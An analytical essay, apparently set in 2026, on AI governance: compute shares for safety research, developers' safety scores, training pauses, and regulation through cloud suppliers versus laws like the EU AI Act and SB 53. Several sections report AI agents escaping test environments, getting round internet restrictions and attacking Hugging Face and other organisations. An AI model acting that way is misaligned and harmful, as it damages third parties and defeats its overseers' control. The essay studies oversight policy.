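The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus warned investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled people, but did not disclose how much the company spends on safety. Anthropic also describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which means managers can move machines between research and customers, and says that demand has historically exceeded supply.

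In a pool like that, the effect of a shortage depends on which uses the developer prioritizes. Suppose Tarn uses 100,000 accelerators for customers, 90,000 to develop new models and 10,000 for safety, and a supplier withdraws 5,000. If Tarn divides the loss in proportion, the safety team loses 250. If Tarn puts customers' contracts and the training schedule first, the safety team loses all 5,000, half of what it had. A small cut in supply could therefore seriously harm safety research at a developer that gives it low priority.

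A larger supply of compute wouldn't necessarily help safety research, since OpenAI's supply grew while its safety team didn't get enough. Reserving a minimum share for safety research would protect researchers during a shortage and give them part of any growth, but somebody would have to stop the developer from relabelling ordinary work as safety research.

A developer can take the extra computing power from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares which option removes more danger for the same loss of service to customers. Taking it from capability research also delays more dangerous models, but makes customers wait longer for better ones. Gan finds that this option removes more danger for the same loss of service if the developer spends more than about 64 per cent of its computing budget on capability research.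 According to its 2026 accounts, one frontier developer spent at least 73 per cent of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers.

In Gan's model, moving a limited amount of computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting chance is lower. In the racing model, even a rule that made every developer spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would leave the chance at 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common limit on capability research. The two papers share a scenario and an author, so neither independently confirms the other, but they suggest that reserving computing power for safety is worth doing and would reduce the risk much less than slowing the race.

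### Do owners behave differently from renters?

If dependence on a supplier made developers more careful, those that rent their machines should have better safety records than those whose parent companies own the machines. Independent ratings allow a rough check. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table compares the scores of the five largest developers outside China in that index with their scores in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), out of a maximum of 4.3.

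| Developer | Main source of computing power | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rents | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Rents | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company owns | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Company owns | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Company or parent owns | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |

The two renters average 2.47 in the latest ratings, and the three owners average 1.33. But with only five developers, this gap could easily be chance. There are ten ways to pick two companies out of five, so the renters would take the top two places one time in ten even if renting had nothing to do with safety.

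Other factors also explain Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores better than renting does. Both companies began with a stated mission to make AI safe, and attracted staff who cared about it. They rent because they were young companies that couldn't afford their own data centres, whereas Google, Meta and SpaceX had large businesses that could pay for machines before they built frontier models. The index also rewards disclosure, and xAI was the only one of the five that did not return the institute's survey. No published cloud contract makes Anthropic's or OpenAI's computing supply depend on safety, so it isn't clear how renting would have improved their scores.

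Changes within a company are somewhat more informative, because its history and founders stay the same. Meta's score rose by 0.22 in about seven months and xAI's fell by 0.52, although both still relied mainly on machines their own groups owned. Anthropic added SpaceX as a major supplier, and its score hardly changed. These comparisons are also imprecise, because the newer index added two indicators and the experts can weigh the evidence as they see fit. But there is no sign in them that who owns a developer's computing power determines how careful the developer is.

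Anthropic, which has the highest score in the table, now rents machines from SpaceX, which owns the developer with the lowest. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, SpaceX's prospectus describes a contract worth $1.25 billion a month that either side can cancel. If SpaceX cancelled it, the developer that the experts consider most careful would lose capability, and its safety researchers might be among the first to lose machines.

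### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training

In the summer of 2026, both developers stopped some training even though they had the chips to continue. These pauses are useful evidence because they count as a change in conduct, unlike a delay caused by missing hardware. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face.

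OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe what the companies say they stopped in August. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the September pause. Much of the affected work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

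| Developer and month | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | In July it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
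| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on internet access |

Security incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. Each pause came within weeks of an incident, and the companies stopped the kinds of work in which models had escaped their limits. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". The Associated Press linked the September pause to other security incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer, rather than to the event on 20 September.

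None of these accounts mentions a shortage of chips, electricity or money. Scarcity may even have made the pauses cheaper. If Tarn stops training for two weeks on 100,000 accelerators rented at $2 an hour each, it still pays about $67 million in rent. When customers are waiting for capacity, it can use many of those machines to serve them and recover some of the cost. It would still fall behind a rival that kept training.

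Competition would normally discourage a developer from pausing, and it may help explain why these pauses were short and partial. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 later that month, despite its chief executive's call for a slower pace. The pauses may also have ended because the companies had finished their repairs, which would be good practice. Neither company has published anything that rules this out.

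The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests how an incident could overcome competition. When the danger is low, both firms racing at full speed is an equilibrium, because neither gains by slowing down alone, and firms that start level cannot sustain a permanent agreement to slow. Faster progress in safety doesn't by itself remove the temptation to race. But an incident that convinces both firms that the danger is greater than they thought could change what each expects to gain from speed, even if their chips and customers stay the same.

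Both companies had serious incidents in the same summer, so each had less reason to fear that the other would get ahead while it paused. They also had reason to fear the government, which had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June. If only one of them had had an incident, in a quieter year, it might have paused for less time or not at all.

Anthropic's prospectus also discloses that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Investors could sue over a misleading statement, so this disclosure is more credible than an ordinary announcement. But Anthropic's huge commitments to buy computing power suggest that it was not preparing to train less in the future.

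### The promise to pause

Six months before the August pause, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

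Anthropic's willingness to stop now depends on its lead, which is close to writing the race model into company policy. Competition is therefore the most direct explanation for the change. Incidents explain it poorly, because a worrying one should have made the promise stricter, and Anthropic disclosed its most serious breaches only in July. The Pentagon dispute was nearing its height the week the policy changed, but it concerned how the military could use Claude, not when Anthropic should stop training.

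Dependence on customers may have added to the competitive pressure. The draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, because releases generate usage and revenue. A long pause would have put that revenue at risk.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, and that some cited what competitors might do. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These three companies and Anthropic face the same competitors but have very different suppliers and finances. Google owns its chips and makes large profits from advertising, so a shortage of computing power or investors' money probably doesn't explain its retreat.

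The reviewers urged Anthropic to restore its pause promise, yet the company's overall score fell by only 0.01. That may be because Anthropic improved in other areas, or because the index has so many indicators that one broken commitment barely affects the score. A pause promise is also hard to grade before a company would have to keep it.

Anthropic's pause in August shows that it can still stop some work without a binding promise to do so, but not whether it would stop for a year, despite heavy losses, while OpenAI continued. Under the new policy, Anthropic would have more room for such a pause if a supplier slowed only its closest competitor, and would lose that room if a supplier slowed only Anthropic, even if the supplier had good reasons.

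## Is acting through suppliers better than regulating developers directly?

A supplier can slow a developer down or cut it off, but a government that regulates the developer directly can specify which tests it must run and punish it for skipping them. Until 2026, hardly any such laws were in force, so there was little to compare. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, which was an early test of two of the new laws.

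### Laws that apply to developers

The European Union has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test a model itself if their answers are inadequate (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). These powers date from 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

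| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, use outside testers, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August; no sanction yet |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January; no public fine |
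| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Begins on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law for frontier developers, SB 315.

The laws in the table apply to developers whether they own or rent their machines, so they reach companies that a cloud provider's conditions can't. Which models they cover still depends on the amount of computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Tarn, the hypothetical developer, used about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in its 90-day training run, so all three laws could cover it.

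### Incidents that the laws didn't foresee

California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called the narrow version a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom has since signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents.

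California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November using older laws. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

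Part of the case rests on the complaint's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. If the court agrees, a misleading safety promise could cost a developer money even when no law required the promise. SB 53 has a similar effect because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims OpenAI broke this rule by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish. But the rule would place fewer limits on a developer that promised less in its framework.

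Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules don't apply during testing unless the model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act on the Hugging Face attack but not on a reckless test that happened to stay contained.

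Acting through suppliers has an advantage over regulating developers directly. Tarn's cloud provider can stop a training run months before the model reaches any market, whether or not the run legally counts as research.

### Who learns the truth, and how quickly

Regulators can ask questions that a supplier has no right to ask, but the answers have been incomplete. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. In October and again in November, it followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, admitted in November that Brussels still lacked an overall picture. She said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). OpenAI, for example,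 says that it discovered the attack only after Hugging Face reported it.

California has also had trouble getting answers from OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. It accuses OpenAI of responding to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Data-centre projects in Texas answered the governor's audit far more readily once their grid connections were at stake. But that audit covered water and power, and a developer has much more reason to withhold details of its failures.

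Direct regulation has also been slow. OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the EU's questions arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, about half a year after the attack. By contrast, the Commerce Department took three days to get Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, and Mastercard and Visa took about a week to cut off Pornhub.

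But those quick decisions were also crude, and the Fable order cut off every customer. Europe is slower partly because the Commission lets the companies respond before it decides whether they did anything wrong.

### How large a penalty has to be

A developer that expects to profit from breaking a rule will obey only if it expects the penalty to cost more. Suppose Tarn earns $10 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and can gain $150 million by releasing a model without the required month of tests. It uses half of its 200,000 accelerators to serve customers and half for training. If a penalty costs L and Tarn thinks it has a probability p of being caught, the penalty deters it when

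p × L > $150 million

| Penalty | Cost to Tarn | Chance of being caught that would deter it |
|---|---|---|
| One fine under SB 53 | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Largest EU fine | $300 million | Above 50% |
| 30-day ban on sales in the EU | $208 million | Above 72% |
| 60-day loss of the accelerators used for training | $288 million in wasted rent | Above 52% |
| 30-day loss of the accelerators that serve customers | $833 million in sales | Above 18% |

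The example leaves out legal costs and damage to reputation, so it understates how much real fines hurt. Even so, an ordinary fine under SB 53 is tiny compared with the value of an early release. The largest EU fine would deter Tarn about as much as losing its training machines for two months, so the EU can impose a serious penalty without a supplier's help. Cutting off the machines that serve customers would be the strongest deterrent, but it would also hurt every hospital or bank that relies on Tarn's model.

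A more thorough check can deter as much as a larger penalty. If an auditor raised the chance of catching Tarn from 30 to 90 per cent, the expected EU fine would rise from $90 million to $270 million, and running the tests would become cheaper than risking the fine.

### A promise with neither a fine nor a cutoff

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page document. The accord neither regulates developers directly nor acts through their suppliers. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the results.

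The accord had no dates until the companies met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" hold the first committee meeting by that date.

These are useful steps, and outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Nvidia signed but missed an opportunity to offer to stop selling chips to signatories that broke their commitments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making the accord legally binding. But Trump issued an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney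 general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If he succeeded, American developers could be left with little beyond the voluntary accord.

### Retaliation through minerals

Governments that use their suppliers as leverage have to expect other governments to do the same. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened its chip controls, and China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began controlling exports of seven rare earths, a group of metals used in chipmaking tools and other products. It extended the controls to more rare earths in October.

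China refines 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

A truce in the autumn of 2025 suspended both the ban and most of the newer controls for a year. China has since extended the suspensions, but only to 10 January 2027 for the rare earths and 27 January 2027 for gallium, germanium and antimony. China's Commerce Ministry has said that the American rule on remote access to chips violates the understandings between the two countries' leaders, and has threatened countermeasures. The rule was meant to slow Chinese developers, but if it causes the truce to collapse,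 American developers could find it harder to get new chips.

Retaliation is mainly a risk of controls based on nationality. China has a reason to retaliate when the United States denies chips to Chinese companies, but it would have much less reason to object if Amazon had to stop serving an American developer that skipped its tests. Direct regulation also carries some risk of retaliation. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal EU proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could add to the dispute.

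### Why leverage wears out

China's power over minerals also depends on how long its customers need to find an alternative. Akimitsu finds that mineral processing is always more geographically concentrated than the deposits themselves, so countries with their own deposits could build refineries, given enough time and money. Threats from Beijing give them more reason to do so, just as American chip controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei.

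The same thing can happen between Tarn and its cloud provider. In an earlier example, Tarn would feel a cutoff after 6 months and need 24 months to replace the provider, so the cutoff would hurt for 18 months. Suppose the provider threatens Tarn today and then relents, but Tarn starts looking for alternatives anyway. A year later, Tarn would need only 12 more months, so the same cutoff would hurt for 6 months, and after 18 months it would hardly hurt.

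How fast this happens depends on what Tarn fears. If the provider only requires a month of tests for each of two releases a year, the tests cost Tarn $300 million annually. That adds about 9 per cent to its yearly rent of about $3.5 billion, which is probably not enough to justify building its own data centres. If a law required the same tests of developers that own their machines, moving wouldn't save Tarn the cost of the tests. Tarn has more to fear from a provider that might cut it off over a political quarrel, because running the tests wouldn't prevent that.

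### Too much power for suppliers

Any rule that relies on a few large suppliers gives them more influence over everyone who needs them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* warns that whoever controls computing infrastructure can influence which companies enter the market and what researchers study. Universities that depend on free cloud credits may already be drifting away from independent safety testing. If Amazon or Google could also decide which developers were safe enough to serve, fewer people might want to publish unflattering test results about their models.

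Governments can also misuse this power. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use, and one court struck the designation down in part while another upheld it in part. Unless the law limits the reasons for withdrawing a licence, a government that can withdraw one for poor testing can also withdraw one to punish criticism.

Sastry and colleagues anticipated several of these dangers and propose five safeguards for controls on computing power:

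- leave out small-scale computing and computing that isn't for AI;
- protect private and commercial information;
- use the controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance;
- review regularly which technologies the controls cover;
- limit the controls with clear legal standards and fair procedures.

The last safeguard would protect most against political misuse, because a regulator would have to give reasons and a developer could appeal. But it would also remove some of the speed that makes acting through suppliers attractive. The first would spare most universities and small companies but miss specialised models that are dangerous but cheap to train, a gap the paper acknowledges. None of the five safeguards would make a supplier less dominant, though a law could reduce that problem by giving suppliers orders to carry out instead of decisions to make.

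### Combining a law, an auditor and a supplier

In a combined design, the legislature would define the duty, an independent auditor would check compliance, and a supplier would withhold computing power if the developer refused to comply. Europe already does something similar for a simpler product, with a law that defines what is forbidden and app distributors that can make it hard to find. On 2 December 2026, a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect. The same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

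For Tarn, which rents its accelerators, the design could work like this:

1. A law requires outside testing for a list of dangerous abilities, with at least 200 attempts at each.
2. The regulator picks an auditor, who tests the weights that Tarn plans to release and reports to the regulator.
3. If Tarn releases the model without the test, the regulator gives it 14 days to explain or appeal.
4. If Tarn loses, the regulator orders its cloud provider to suspend the 100,000 training accelerators for 60 days. The machines that serve customers keep running unless the released model is itself dangerous.
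5. The provider restores the machines early if Tarn withdraws the model and completes the test.

The provider only carries out orders, so its conflicts of interest matter much less. An auditor who expects a test before every release would almost certainly notice if Tarn skipped one, so a $288 million penalty is enough to outweigh the $150 million gain. The law would have to protect the provider from breach-of-contract claims. If Tarn used two providers, the order would have to go to both. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 gives cloud providers this job, so this approach would require new legislation.

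Now suppose that a second developer, Halden, owns 200,000 accelerators and is buying another 100,000 over the next year.

| Part of the design | Tarn, which rents | Halden, which owns |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Applies | Applies |
| Auditor's evidence | Tarn's models, plus the provider's separate records of use | Halden's models and Halden's own records |
| Order to suspend training machines | The provider switches off 100,000 | Halden has to switch off its own |
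| 60-day halt in chip deliveries | Little immediate effect | About 16,400 chips arrive late, equal to 8% of its fleet |

The first two parts still work for Halden, although the auditor has no outside records to compare with the company's. The sanction fails. Outsiders can switch off Halden's accelerators only by cutting their power, which would also stop any other developer renting machines at the site. If Halden had its own gas turbines, the utility couldn't cut the power. A two-month halt in deliveries would be a mild inconvenience, though a halt lasting years would hurt more.

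A regulator could directly order Halden to suspend training, but Halden would obey only if it feared a fine or a court. Florida's attorney general has tried this with OpenAI by asking a judge for a temporary order to stop it from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). The EU could also keep Halden's model off its market. That would hurt Halden if it earned much of its revenue in Europe, but not if it mainly used the model internally.

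If losing computing power were the only penalty, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two renters with the best safety ratings, would face it, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly wouldn't. Legislators would therefore need a fine or a ban on sales that costs Halden about as much as a suspension costs Tarn. The EU's largest fine, 3 per cent of revenue, would roughly match that cost if Halden also had revenue of $10 billion a year. For a company the size of Google, the same percentage would be far more than it could gain by releasing one model a month early.
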